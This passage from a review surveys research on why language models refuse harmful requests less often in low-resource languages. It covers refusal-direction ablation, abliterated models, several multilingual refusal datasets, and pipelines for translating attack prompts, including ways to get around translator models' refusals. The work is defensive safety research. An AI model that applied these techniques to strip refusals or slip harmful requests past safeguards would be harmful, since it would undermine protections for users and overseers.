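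That claim is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English, well outside the margin of error. The figures in the Bashkir and Tajik columns are also fragile, because the model had refused only about 69 of the 572 test prompts in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik. The similarity between the Bashkir and English directions peaks several layers after the layer where Ivanova extracted them, so some of the failure may come from using the wrong layer. The experiment covers one model and uses machine translations that Ivanova checked through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

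The addition test matters more for developers. Adding the English direction cut Qwen's compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, so the model could refuse requests in languages where it rarely did so on its own.

### Recognized but not refused

A model that is able to refuse could still fail to do so because it doesn't recognize the harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

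The researchers computed one direction in the models' activations from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. They then measured how often a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The result was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests.

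Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses anything scoring above 50. In English, harmful prompts score around 80 and harmless ones around 20, while in Sinhala they score around 45 and 5. The harmful Sinhala prompts still score above the harmless ones, but the model refuses none of them. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the refusal direction to bring refusals back in the weaker languages. Moving the cut-off using one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often made the scores much better at classifying prompts. Some steering methods build on this result and change activations without retraining.

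This suggests that the models recognize harmful prompts but trigger refusal too weakly, though the evidence is limited in two ways. PolyRefuse uses ordinary instructions as its harmless prompts, not harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two groups by topic alone. The result also varied by model. On prompts from other safety benchmarks, the best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing), while a similar classifier for Llama reached 0.77 on MultiJail and 0.71 on an Indonesian set. Poor recognition may therefore still explain a good part of the gap for Llama.

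### Evidence against a shared sense of harm

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate a set of risky questions from English, and native speakers corrected the results. The native speakers then rewrote each question as a localized attack, replacing its people, places and expressions with ones from the target culture while keeping the harmful intent.

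For each language the researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, as in the formula above, and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A figure of 100% would mean that harmful prompts shift the activations as far along the English direction in Hausa as they do in English. Across four languages and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 12 figures for literal translations were below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Localizing the prompts barely changed these figures (Swahili in Llama was 27.7%). The literal and localized versions pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means identical).

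For these models, the language of a request seems to matter much more than how local its wording is. But the similarity between the two versions is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmful and harmless prompts were separable in Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen models of similar size. A small positive component could still be enough to rank prompts correctly, but a negative one, such as the −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, could not. The teams used different prompts, layers and directions, any of which might explain the conflict.

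Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence on the mechanism, because they showed that removing their direction stops refusals. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the models and call their evidence correlational. They also measured behaviour indirectly, using the probability that a model would produce one of a fixed list of refusal phrases. That probability averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt, but a refusal worded differently would not count. Their native speakers saw several kinds of failure in the answers. Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which fits a missing trigger. Qwen's answers in Amharic often contained corrupted script, which looks more like a failure to handle the language at all.

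### Shared pathways and language identity

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the shared mechanism in smaller parts of the model. They searched for neurons that contribute much more to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers into "safety pathways" if they tended to fire together or if changing one changed the other. Some of the pathways they found in English also appeared in other languages.

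Replacing the shared pathways' activations with their average for harmless prompts raised the attack success rate on translated AdvBench requests from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways in Qwen3-8B left the rate at 32.3%. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer before this change.

This supports the idea that refusals in other languages depend partly on mechanisms that English also uses. In Qwen, disabling only the shared pathways unexpectedly did more damage than disabling the full set that contains them (91.7% against 82.7%). Some of the other pathways may work against refusal, or disabling the full set may have made the answers less coherent, in which case the attack success rate would understate the damage.

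Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the pathway neurons, on harmful requests in English and in translation. When they left one language out of the training data, Gemma's attack success rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% in the omitted languages. But the training data included translations into the other languages, so this result doesn't show how well refusals would carry over from English alone.

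Pathways that several languages share may also help control which language the model writes in. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared three open models in eight languages, none of them low-resource. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into simpler features, to find the five features most closely tied to harmful answers, to harmless answers and to each language. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, where the safety features were strongest, harm features and language features pointed in similar directions, but in Gemma they mostly didn't.

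Because of this overlap, changing a model's harm features can also change the language it answers in. When the researchers switched off the harm features for Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also began to drift out of Hindi, while Gemma did not. When they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, the share of Qwen's output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. Anyone who changes a model's refusals in one language should therefore check that it still answers in that language.

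Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that English shared the fewest safety features with the other languages in all three models. That is surprising if refusals spread from English, and it seems to contradict the nearly parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found. The two measures are very different, since Wang and colleagues averaged over all activations, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared five features per language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also did not train any model on English refusals, so their result raises a doubt about transfer from English but does not measure it.

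### What to check before paying for translation

None of these experiments on model internals trained a model to refuse in English only and then checked whether its geometry had predicted the result in other languages. The closest to a direct test is the English-only training run in RefusEU, a 2026 refusal dataset in 12 European languages. Until someone runs such a test in low-resource languages, developers can use the internal measurements to help diagnose a failure, but not to predict how much translated training will help.

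Finding out which languages need translated training data takes some translation too, because a developer needs harmful and harmless test prompts in each language. A few hundred of each is enough to be useful. Machine translation is cheap, so in languages that don't need the training data, most of the savings come from not having native speakers check it.

A sensible first check is to have the model restate each request in English. If it gets most of them wrong, a low attack success rate does not mean that the model is safe in that language, and training on translated attacks can wait until it understands more. The developer should test again after any upgrade, since better comprehension could reveal that refusals had not carried over.

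Translating attacks will add little protection against plain requests if the model understands them and already refuses nearly all of them, as Gemma 2 did in 13 of the 14 PolyRefuse languages. Translation might still help against jailbreak prompts, which these experiments mostly did not test.

If a model understands harmful requests in a language but still complies, a developer with access to its activations can score those requests and matched benign prompts along a direction taken from languages in which the model refuses well. Clearly separated scores suggest that the model needs a better trigger for refusal, which a fairly small translated set might supply. That is a guess based on the finding that a couple of examples can reset a cut-off, and fine-tuning may need many more. Poorly separated scores suggest that the model has to learn to recognize harm in that language, which probably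 takes a larger and more varied dataset.

The toxicity work offers a signal that takes less work to measure. Using 200 prompts in English and another language, Li and colleagues measured how often a model's representation of a translated prompt was closest to that of its English original. Across 17 languages, this accuracy correlated at 0.73 with how much English-only training reduced toxicity, accounting for about half of the variation. Nobody has shown that it predicts the transfer of refusals equally well, but it could help a developer decide which languages to test first.

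## Choosing the languages to translate into

Machine translation is cheap enough that a developer could translate an attack set into every language a translation service offers. Checking the results costs far more. Neuwinger and colleagues produced prompts in 60 languages, but fluent speakers rated samples in only 11 of them, with one or two raters for most. Most of a fixed budget therefore goes to native speakers' time, and the developer has to decide which languages to spend it on.

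### Five criteria

The refusal gap, meaning how much less often the model refuses harmful requests in a language than in English, matters most when choosing languages, since a language without one needs no translated attacks. The developer has to measure the gap because a language's resource class predicts it poorly, as GPT-4's results in Zulu and Swahili showed.

The number of speakers matters too, but how much depends on whom the developer is worried about. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) lists the EU's 24 official languages with their share of Common Crawl and their number of first-language speakers in the EU. Latvian, Irish and Maltese are the only ones with less than 0.1% of the text each, and together they have about 2.2 million speakers, compared with 82.8 million for German. A developer who mainly wants to protect ordinary users would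 start with German if it had any gap in refusals. But someone who sets out to misuse a model can pick any language that a translation service covers, and would pick the one where refusals are weakest, however few people speak it.

The model also has to understand the language well enough for translated attacks to help. Published lists of supported languages aren't enough to determine this, because they can leave out languages in which the model can still answer. In 2024, for example, Anthropic named three languages other than English in which Claude was especially good, but said it knew more than a dozen.

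Translator quality affects how much a developer gets for its money. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 translated examples that had passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The experiment covered only one language and used general examples of good answers, not refusals, but it suggests that a developer should translate well into a few languages before adding more.

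The last criterion is relatedness to languages that the training data already covers. If refusal training in Spanish carries over easily to Portuguese, paying for translations into both would be a waste. This criterion has the most experimental evidence, but that evidence is less encouraging than it first looks.

### Ranking languages by how much text they have

To avoid testing every language, one can rank languages by how much text is available and start with those that have the least. Kanepajs and colleagues tested how well such a ranking would have worked in 2024. They took 200 prompts from OR-Bench, a public test set for over-refusal. Half were harmful, and half were harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. They translated the prompts from English into the other 23 official EU languages with Google Translate, sent every version to five leading models and had GPT-4o mini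 label the answers.

They then fitted a logistic regression for each model:

P(the model answers a harmful prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

X is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, and a negative β₁ means the model answers more harmful prompts in languages with less text. β₁ was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both clearly different from zero. It was −0.10 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and +0.06 for Llama 3.1 405B, none of them statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, the fitted rate at which GPT-4o answers harmful prompts is about 4% in English and 13% in Maltese. None of the models refused harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text.

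So the ranking would have been some use for two of the five models. Even for those two, the rates may be slightly too high, because a native speaker found that 2 of the 19 harmful prompts GPT-4o answered in Latvian had become harmless in translation. All five models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it is a good reason to measure each model separately.

### RefusEU and its four language mixes

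Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested directly how refusals spread between languages. They built RefusEU, which covers English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Unlike most multilingual attack sets, it doesn't consist of translations:

1. A language model wrote harmful questions directly in each language, covering 14 categories of harm and ten attack styles, such as slang or role play. This gave more than 100,000 questions per language.
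2. The researchers kept only questions that two guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) both called unsafe.
3. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each question. An abliterated version of the same model, one whose refusal direction someone had removed, wrote a compliant answer.
4. The researchers kept a pair of answers if both guard models called the refusal safe and at least one called the compliant answer unsafe.

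This left 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test questions in each language. A reviewer read 100 pairs per language in English translation and found that all 1,200 refusals were sound. Of the 100 compliant answers reviewed in each language, 96 were actually dangerous in Polish but only 57 in German.

Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to train abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to prefer the refusals. They compared four mixes of languages. The table gives average attack success rates on the test questions, first for all 12 languages and then for the six Slavic and Baltic languages, which the paper calls low-resource.

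| Training mix | Pairs | 8B, all 12 | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated model) | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
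| Original model, before abliteration | – | 10.25% | 18.49% | 3.01% | 4.42% |

Training on more languages clearly helped the 70B model. The English-only version answered 19.80% of the harmful questions in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 7.43% and 2.43% for the original Llama. With all 12 languages, the highest rate was 1.47%, in Slovenian.

The results for the 8B model were nearly the opposite. The balanced mix was the worst of the four, and the mix without English was the best. According to the paper's text, the balanced mix had the lowest attack success rates for both models, but the paper's table contradicts this for the 8B. The main conclusion, that English-only training is not enough, therefore depends on the results for the 70B model. The 8B trained only on English answered far fewer harmful questions than the original Llama 8B, including in the low-resource languages.

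Training on English only also made the 8B model worse at everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a text, in low-resource languages. A judge model rated how well the answers did the job from 1 to 5, and the average for these languages was 2.05 before training, 1.71 after the balanced mix and 1.14 after English only. The 8B models also often replied in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal, so some of the low attack success rates may come from models that refuse too much.

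### Why the mixes are hard to compare

The balanced mix has 12 times as many pairs as the English-only one, and the researchers went through each mix three times, so the balanced model had 12 times as much training. The 70B's improvement could come from the extra languages, the extra data or both. An English-only mix of 34,668 pairs would have separated the two, but the paper doesn't include one. The fairest comparison is between the balanced mix and the one without English, because they are nearly the same size. Adding English to the latter cut the 70B's rate from 2.01% to 0.47% but raised the 8B's from 2.13% to 3.52%.

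The starting models are a second problem. Abliteration removes a model's refusals without undoing the rest of its safety training, so a little English data may restore refusals that Llama had already learned in several languages. A model without any earlier safety training might gain much less. Restored refusals can't fully explain the 8B results, though, because in Slovenian the original 8B answered 33.65% of the harmful questions and the English-only version answered 2.09%. Part of that improvement may be because the test questions came from the same process as the training ones. On two outside toxicity benchmarks, the averages for the four 8B mixes were within about a point of each other.

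There also seems to be a lot of noise between training runs. The 70B model trained on everything except English saw 2,889 Polish pairs and still answered 8.25% of the harmful Polish questions. The 70B model trained on the six high-resource languages saw no Polish and answered 0.10%. With 1,400 test questions, random variation in which questions are chosen moves a rate near 5% by only about one point either way. The paper reports one run per mix, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

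### Training in one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the abliterated 8B on each language separately and tested every version in all 12. Every run used the same number of pairs, so dataset size can't explain the differences between them. The second column below gives averages calculated from the published results. The other columns compare training in a language with training in English as ways to protect that language.

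| Training language | Average rate over 12 languages | Rate in the training language | Rate in that language after English training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.14% | 4.29% |
| German | 5.8% | 1.21% | 1.67% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 3.43% | 2.04% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 0.79% | 0.43% |
| Czech | 8.3% | 1.24% | 2.41% |
| Slovenian | 10.8% | 1.57% | 2.09% |
| Italian | 10.8% | 4.71% | 2.86% |
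| Slovak | 11.2% | 5.00% | 3.63% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 4.86% | 0.36% |
| Lithuanian | 15.1% | 4.96% | 3.41% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 8.07% | 6.16% |

English was the best source by a clear margin. In seven of the other 11 languages, the model trained in English answered fewer harmful questions than the model trained in that language. Latvian was the worst source. The Latvian-trained model still answered 35% of the harmful questions in English.

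According to the paper, refusals spread well between related languages, and some pairs support this. The Polish-trained model answered 5.60% of the harmful questions in Czech, and the Spanish-trained one answered 1.93% in Portuguese. But the English-trained model answered only 2.41% in Czech and 0.36% in Portuguese, so a developer who already had English data would have gained nothing by training in the related language instead. Other related pairs did badly. The rate was 13.79% in Latvian after training in Lithuanian, 13.36% in Italian after training in French, and 17.14% in Slovenian after training in Slovak.

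Averaging by language family makes the pattern easier to see. Each figure below is the average attack success rate in one language family after training in a language from the same family or a different one. The averages exclude cases where the training and test languages are the same.

| Trained in | Tested in Romance languages | Tested in Slavic languages | Tested in Baltic languages |
|---|---|---|---|
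| English | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| German | 4.6% | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| A Romance language | 6.6% | 8.9% | 17.1% |
| A Slavic language | 7.5% | 8.0% | 17.3% |
| A Baltic language | 16.9% | 20.4% | 15.9% |

Training on a Slavic language protected other Slavic languages about one point better than training on a Romance language did, and Romance languages had a similar advantage in protecting each other. These advantages were very small compared with the differences between individual source languages. Relatedness mattered most for Baltic sources, which gave almost no protection outside their own family and only a little within it.

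It isn't clear why some sources work so much better than others. The amount of text doesn't explain it, since Spanish has more than twice Polish's share of Common Crawl and did no better. The quality of the pairs, at least as the reviewer judged it, doesn't explain it either, since only 63 of the 100 compliant French answers were dangerous, yet French was the second-best source. The strength of English fits Ivanova's finding that the English refusal direction worked in every language she tested. It may also reflect what was in Llama's original safety training.

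These results come from one small model and 12 European languages. Latvian has the least text of the 12, with 0.09% of Common Crawl, and Maltese, which is not among them, has about a twentieth as much. The results therefore provide little evidence about languages like Zulu or Hmong, where refusals trained in English failed most often in 2023.

### Grouping languages into clusters

A developer who wants to cover 100 languages can't translate into all of them with care, and family trees give only rough guidance on which to choose. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, chose by how similar languages look to a model. CREST is a guard model that labels requests safe or unsafe in 100 languages, after training on data in 13. The researchers built it on XLM-R, an older multilingual model that turns text into vectors:

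1. They machine-translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages.
2. They ran every sentence through XLM-R and averaged the vectors of its words and word pieces, which gave one vector per sentence. They then averaged the sentences to get one vector per language.
3. They grouped the 100 language vectors with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They chose eight clusters.
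4. From each cluster they picked between one and three well-resourced languages.
5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

The 13 languages were English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The clusters only partly match language families. For example, Basque is grouped with the Romance languages, and Hungarian and Uzbek are grouped with the Slavic ones. The choice of eight clusters is also hard to follow. Bansal and Mishra say it gave "maximal inertia", but inertia measures how spread out the points are within their clusters, so lower is better, and adding clusters normally lowers it.

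The tests of CREST used six sets of requests, machine-translated into 11 low-resource languages that it had not trained on. The scores are F1, which combines how many unsafe requests a classifier catches with how often it is right when it calls one unsafe (100 is perfect). The larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 in the 11 other languages, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese.

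Four of the six test sets behind this apparent near-perfect transfer contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would score 100 on them. On the two sets that also include harmless requests, the average fell from 78.1 in English to 73.7 in the held-out languages on one and from 85.2 to 81.3 on the other. These drops of about four points are still small.

Two smaller experiments tested the clusters. Bansal and Mishra trained separate classifiers on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each on 15 languages from the Indic cluster. The classifier trained on Hindi, the best-resourced language, averaged 85.6, compared with 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi. The Hindi classifier did slightly better on Sindhi than the one trained on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6), but slightly worse on Assamese than one trained on Assamese (83.9 against 84.7).

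They also compared Hindi with Chinese as a source:

| Trained on | Six Indic languages | Six East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training within the right cluster improved results by 3.6 points for the Indic languages and by less than one point for the others. Using both sources worked better than using either alone, though the combined set was presumably also larger. As in RefusEU, a well-resourced language was usually a better source than a poorly resourced one, and similarity between languages mattered less than the method assumes.

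Bansal and Mishra left out the most useful comparison, which would be to train the same model on 13 languages picked at random or on English alone, so the clusters may have contributed little to the result. CREST's task is also easier than a chatbot's, because it only has to recognize a harmful request, not refuse it. The clusters are a sensible way to choose a first batch of languages from across the world, but CREST's scores don't show that refusals would transfer to other languages as well.

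### Spending a fixed budget

Since relatedness and corpus share both predict so poorly, a developer will probably do better by choosing languages a few at a time and measuring after each batch than by fixing the whole list in advance. One way to do this is:

1. Measure the attack success rate and over-refusal in every language the model can follow. Set the others aside for now.
2. Finish the English refusal training and measure again. English was the best source in RefusEU, and the English attacks need no translation.
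3. Rank the languages that still have a gap, using the formula below.
4. Pay for checked translations in the top one or two, retrain, and measure all the languages again, including those left out.
5. Rank the remaining languages again with the new gaps, and repeat until the money runs out.

The ranking can use a rough estimate of how many harmful answers each dollar would prevent:

priority = (refusal gap × harmful requests per month × share of the gap that training closes) / cost of checking

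Until the first batch gives some evidence, the developer has to guess what share of the gap training will close. The guess should be lower for languages with poor machine translation or where the model often misunderstands requests.

As an invented example, suppose the budget covers two of three languages, checking costs the same in each, and training would close the whole gap.

| Language | Refusal gap | Harmful requests per month | Harmful answers prevented |
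|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 20 points | 2,000 | 400 |
| C | 12 points | 10,000 | 1,200 |

On these figures, the developer would translate into A and C. But if A is translated first and C's gap then falls from 12 points to 3 without any C data, translating into C could prevent only 300 harmful answers a month. If B's figures haven't changed, B should then be the second language. Such a drop in C's gap is plausible, since Neuwinger and colleagues found that languages left out of their training data improved almost as much as those included. Choosing one language at a time only works if retraining is cheap compared with paying reviewers, which is more likely for a small model than for a very large one.

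The formula counts requests from a model's existing users, so it undervalues B when the threat is a determined attacker, who would choose B for its 20-point gap. A developer whose model could give seriously dangerous help should translate into B first, regardless of how many people speak it.

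## Translating the attacks step by step

To build a translated attack set, the developer chooses English seed prompts, splits them into training and test sets, translates them, pairs each translation with a refusal and records how each prompt was produced. Mistakes in the early steps do the most harm, because one bad seed becomes a bad prompt in every language.

### Choosing the seeds

A translated set has the same mix of topics as the English prompts it came from. Neuwinger and colleagues drew the 2,500 seeds for the MSafeTemp training data at random from the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Erotic content was the most common seed topic among the finished prompts, at 21.6%. Biological and chemical misuse was not among the ten most common, although it accounts for 10.9% of the prompts they built from HarmBench. A developer who worries most about weapons should therefore pick seeds by topic.

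This is also the time to remove duplicates. In MSafeTemp, a single duplicate seed could produce as many as 660 harmful prompts (15 variants in each of 44 languages) from which the model would learn almost nothing new. Near-duplicates can also make the test less reliable, because two seeds that ask for the same thing in different words can end up on opposite sides of the split between training and test sets.

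### Splitting the seeds before translating

The developer next assigns each seed, with all its later versions, to either training or testing, as in MSafeTemp. If the developer instead translated 2,500 seeds into 44 languages and then set aside a random fifth of the 110,000 translations for testing, a typical test prompt would have about 34 translations of the same request in the training set. A low attack success rate would then be little evidence of how the model handles new requests.

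*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on a guard model trained in 46 languages, describes a wider version of the rule. Each group contains an English prompt, its harmless counterpart, any jailbreak-style rewordings and all the translations. A hash function assigns the whole group to one set. Because the function always gives the same output for the same input, rebuilding the data reproduces the split.

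The RefusEU questions have no shared seeds, so Krasnodębska and colleagues grouped them by attack style and harm category and kept each group, in all its languages, on the same side of the data split.

Splitting by seed prevents only leaks that the developer would cause. The 500 MSafeTemp test seeds come from the public training portion of WildGuardMix, so other developers may already have trained their models on the English originals. If they did, those models' English attack success rates on this test are too low, and their refusal gaps look wider than they are.

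### Four ways to produce the attacks

**Dedicated translation systems** are built only to translate. Examples include Google Translate, DeepL and the open models NLLB, OPUS-MT and mBART-50. They are cheap, and they have no refusal training that would make them decline to translate an attack. The WildGuardMix seeds that Neuwinger and colleagues print in full are each a little under 1,000 characters long. At Google's 2023 price of two cents per thousand characters, translating 2,500 seeds of that length would cost about $50 per language.

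Machine translation is less reliable for low-resource languages. To translate prompts for the CREST guard model, Bansal and Mishra used the best of OPUS-MT, mBART-50 and GPT-4o for each high-resource language, but found all three inaccurate in low-resource ones. They switched to Sarvam-Translate, a specialist model, for Indian languages and to GPT-4.1 for the rest, then compared a subset of the translations with Google Translate's. This kind of comparison can't detect errors that both systems make.

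**General language models**, the kind behind chatbots, can follow instructions about how a translation should sound. The prompts in *HaloGuard 1.0* specify the script, level of formality and use of loanwords for each language. They also require the model to name the original's tone before translating, because models tend to turn slangy requests into polished prose. The company used four models: one for East Asian and Indian languages, one for Arabic-script languages, one for European and Southeast Asian languages, and one for seven African languages.

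Language models make different errors from dedicated translation systems. One model fell into repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Others softened the request or translated their own instructions along with it.

**Professional translators.** Deng and colleagues hired native speakers for MultiJail, which needed only 315 prompts in nine languages. At an assumed rate of ten cents a word, translating 2,500 seeds of 150 words each would cost $37,500 per language, 750 times the machine price. The translators would also have to read a lot of disturbing material. There may be legal risk too, since *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) mentions prosecutions over the translation of extremist content.

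A cheaper compromise is to have people check machine translations. According to Bansal and Mishra, the safety dataset PolyGuardMix combines real multilingual conversations with human-verified translations of WildGuardMix, for a total of 1.9 million examples in 17 languages.

**Writing attacks directly in the target language.** For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues translated only the instructions, the list of crimes and the attack styles from Polish, using DeepL, and had a model write the attacks in each language. In a pilot with 500 prompts per language, Mistral Small 24B produced unsafe questions more reliably than Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote attacks more readily in English than in Polish. This method therefore also depends on what the generator refuses to write. It is wasteful too, since the researchers generated more than 100,000 questions per language to get about 4,300 usable ones,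 each with a pair of answers.

The questions sound less like translations, but they no longer match across languages. The abliterated Llama 8B answered 79% of the harmful questions in Polish and only 26% in German. Because the questions differed, the gap could come from how the model handles German or from the German questions themselves. People can also write attacks directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues credit a 2024 team led by Aakanksha with the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts, in eight languages.

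| Method | Coverage | Cost | Typical errors | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated translation systems | Widest, but weak in many low-resource languages | About $50 per language for 2,500 long seeds | Wrong word senses, lost intent | Yong and colleagues (Google Translate), Shen and colleagues (NLLB), Bansal and Mishra (OPUS-MT, mBART-50) |
| General language models | 46 languages in *HaloGuard 1.0* | Depends on the model; checks add to it | Refusals, softened requests, loops | *HaloGuard 1.0*, Bansal and Mishra |
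| Professional translators | Nine languages in MultiJail | About $37,500 per language at ten cents a word | Few, but needs a second reader | Deng and colleagues |
| Writing in the target language | 12 languages in RefusEU | Over 20 questions generated for each one kept | Harmless questions, no match with English | Krasnodębska and colleagues |

### When the translator refuses

General language models used to translate an attack set have usually had refusal training, so they may refuse to translate some of the prompts. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the translating models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in low-resource languages.

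Models also refuse to translate much milder text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B declined up to 8% of requests to translate some collections of social media posts and similar writing. Asking for a faithful translation can increase refusals, as the model refused more often when it was told to keep the profanity.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, both now old, on a standard set of ordinary sentences. GPT-3.5 left 0.55% of the translations blank and PaLM-2 left 0.12%. One sentence about an apartment exploding was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter in Czech. In an attack set, gaps like these would leave some requests missing from some languages, so comparisons between languages would no longer use the same seeds.

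Blank answers are easy to spot, but a model can also reply with something other than a translation. In one example from *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), Claude 3.5 responded to an offensive phrase by asking for more context. Any check for refusals also has to work in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a Swahili refusal that a filter for English refusal phrases missed, so the refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt.

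A model can also translate an attack badly without refusing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) separates outright refusals from responses that add a warning, add moral commentary, or soften the explicit details. Softening is probably the worst of the three for refusal training, because the result looks like a normal translation and keeps its "harmful" label, so the developer trains a model to refuse a mild request. Outright refusals are also unlikely to be random. If the model refuses the most explicit prompts most often, the translated set will be milder than the English one.

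Models don't always refuse, however. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* argues that a model may translate harmful text faithfully because the task looks innocent. A model specialized for translation is a safer choice. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned for translation refused to translate toxic text less often than Llama 3 in every language tested. But using the fine-tuned model improved the detection of toxic text only in better-resourced languages, so fewer refusals did not make up for weak translation in the others.

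### Translating a template without the harm

MSafeTemp gets around these refusals by removing the harmful part of a request before translation and putting something similar back afterwards. Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google, does the writing, and GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, acts as judge, so that no model family marks its own work. The steps are:

1. **Extract.** Gemma replaces the few words that make the request harmful with typed slots, labels such as `illicit_substance` that name a kind of thing. The judge checks that the template makes sense on its own, that the labels are clear, that the intent survives and that the rest of the text matches the seed. Gemma gets up to two more tries before the pipeline drops the seed.
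2. **Translate.** Gemma translates the text around the slots and leaves the labels in English. The judge checks the meaning, the slots and the language. If it finds a fault, Gemma edits only the faulty words, for up to three rounds.
3. **Reword.** Gemma writes two paraphrases of the translated template, and the judge checks them.
4. **Refill.** Gemma proposes five sets of fillers, in the target language, for each of the three wordings.
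5. **Judge again.** The judge checks that each finished prompt is harmful, coherent, in the right language and faithful to the original framing.

An invented example with harmless fillers, modelled on one of the German templates, shows how this works:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| English template | Write a message calling on `target_group` to take part in the `activity` against `target`. |
| German template | Schreibe eine Nachricht, in der `target_group` dazu aufgerufen wird, an der `activity` gegen `target` teilzunehmen. |
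| Refilled in German | Schreibe eine Nachricht, in der die Nachbarn dazu aufgerufen werden, an der Unterschriftenaktion gegen den Fluglärm teilzunehmen. |

The German sentence calls on the neighbours to join a petition against aircraft noise. The verb changed from *wird* to *werden* because "neighbours" is plural, so a program that pasted words into the slots would have produced ungrammatical German. Other languages are even harder, since Zulu prefixes and Korean particles depend on the word they attach to. Gemma therefore writes the whole sentence around its fillers.

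The benign twins and the localized attacks come from the same templates with different fillers.

Gemma can still refuse under this method, because it has to write a harmful request in the refilling step. Neuwinger and colleagues say it refuses less often when it works from an abstract template. Having Gemma translate the same seeds directly would show how much of the benefit comes from the templates and how much from Gemma's tendency to comply.

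### Working through the counts

The pipeline had to produce 110,000 templates, one for each of 2,500 seeds in 44 languages, including English. After retries and repairs, 109,425 of them (99.5%) passed, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how often the first attempt worked.

Three wordings with five sets of fillers each allow up to 15 harmful variants per seed and language:

110,000 × 15 = 1,650,000

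The finished set falls somewhat short of this ceiling:

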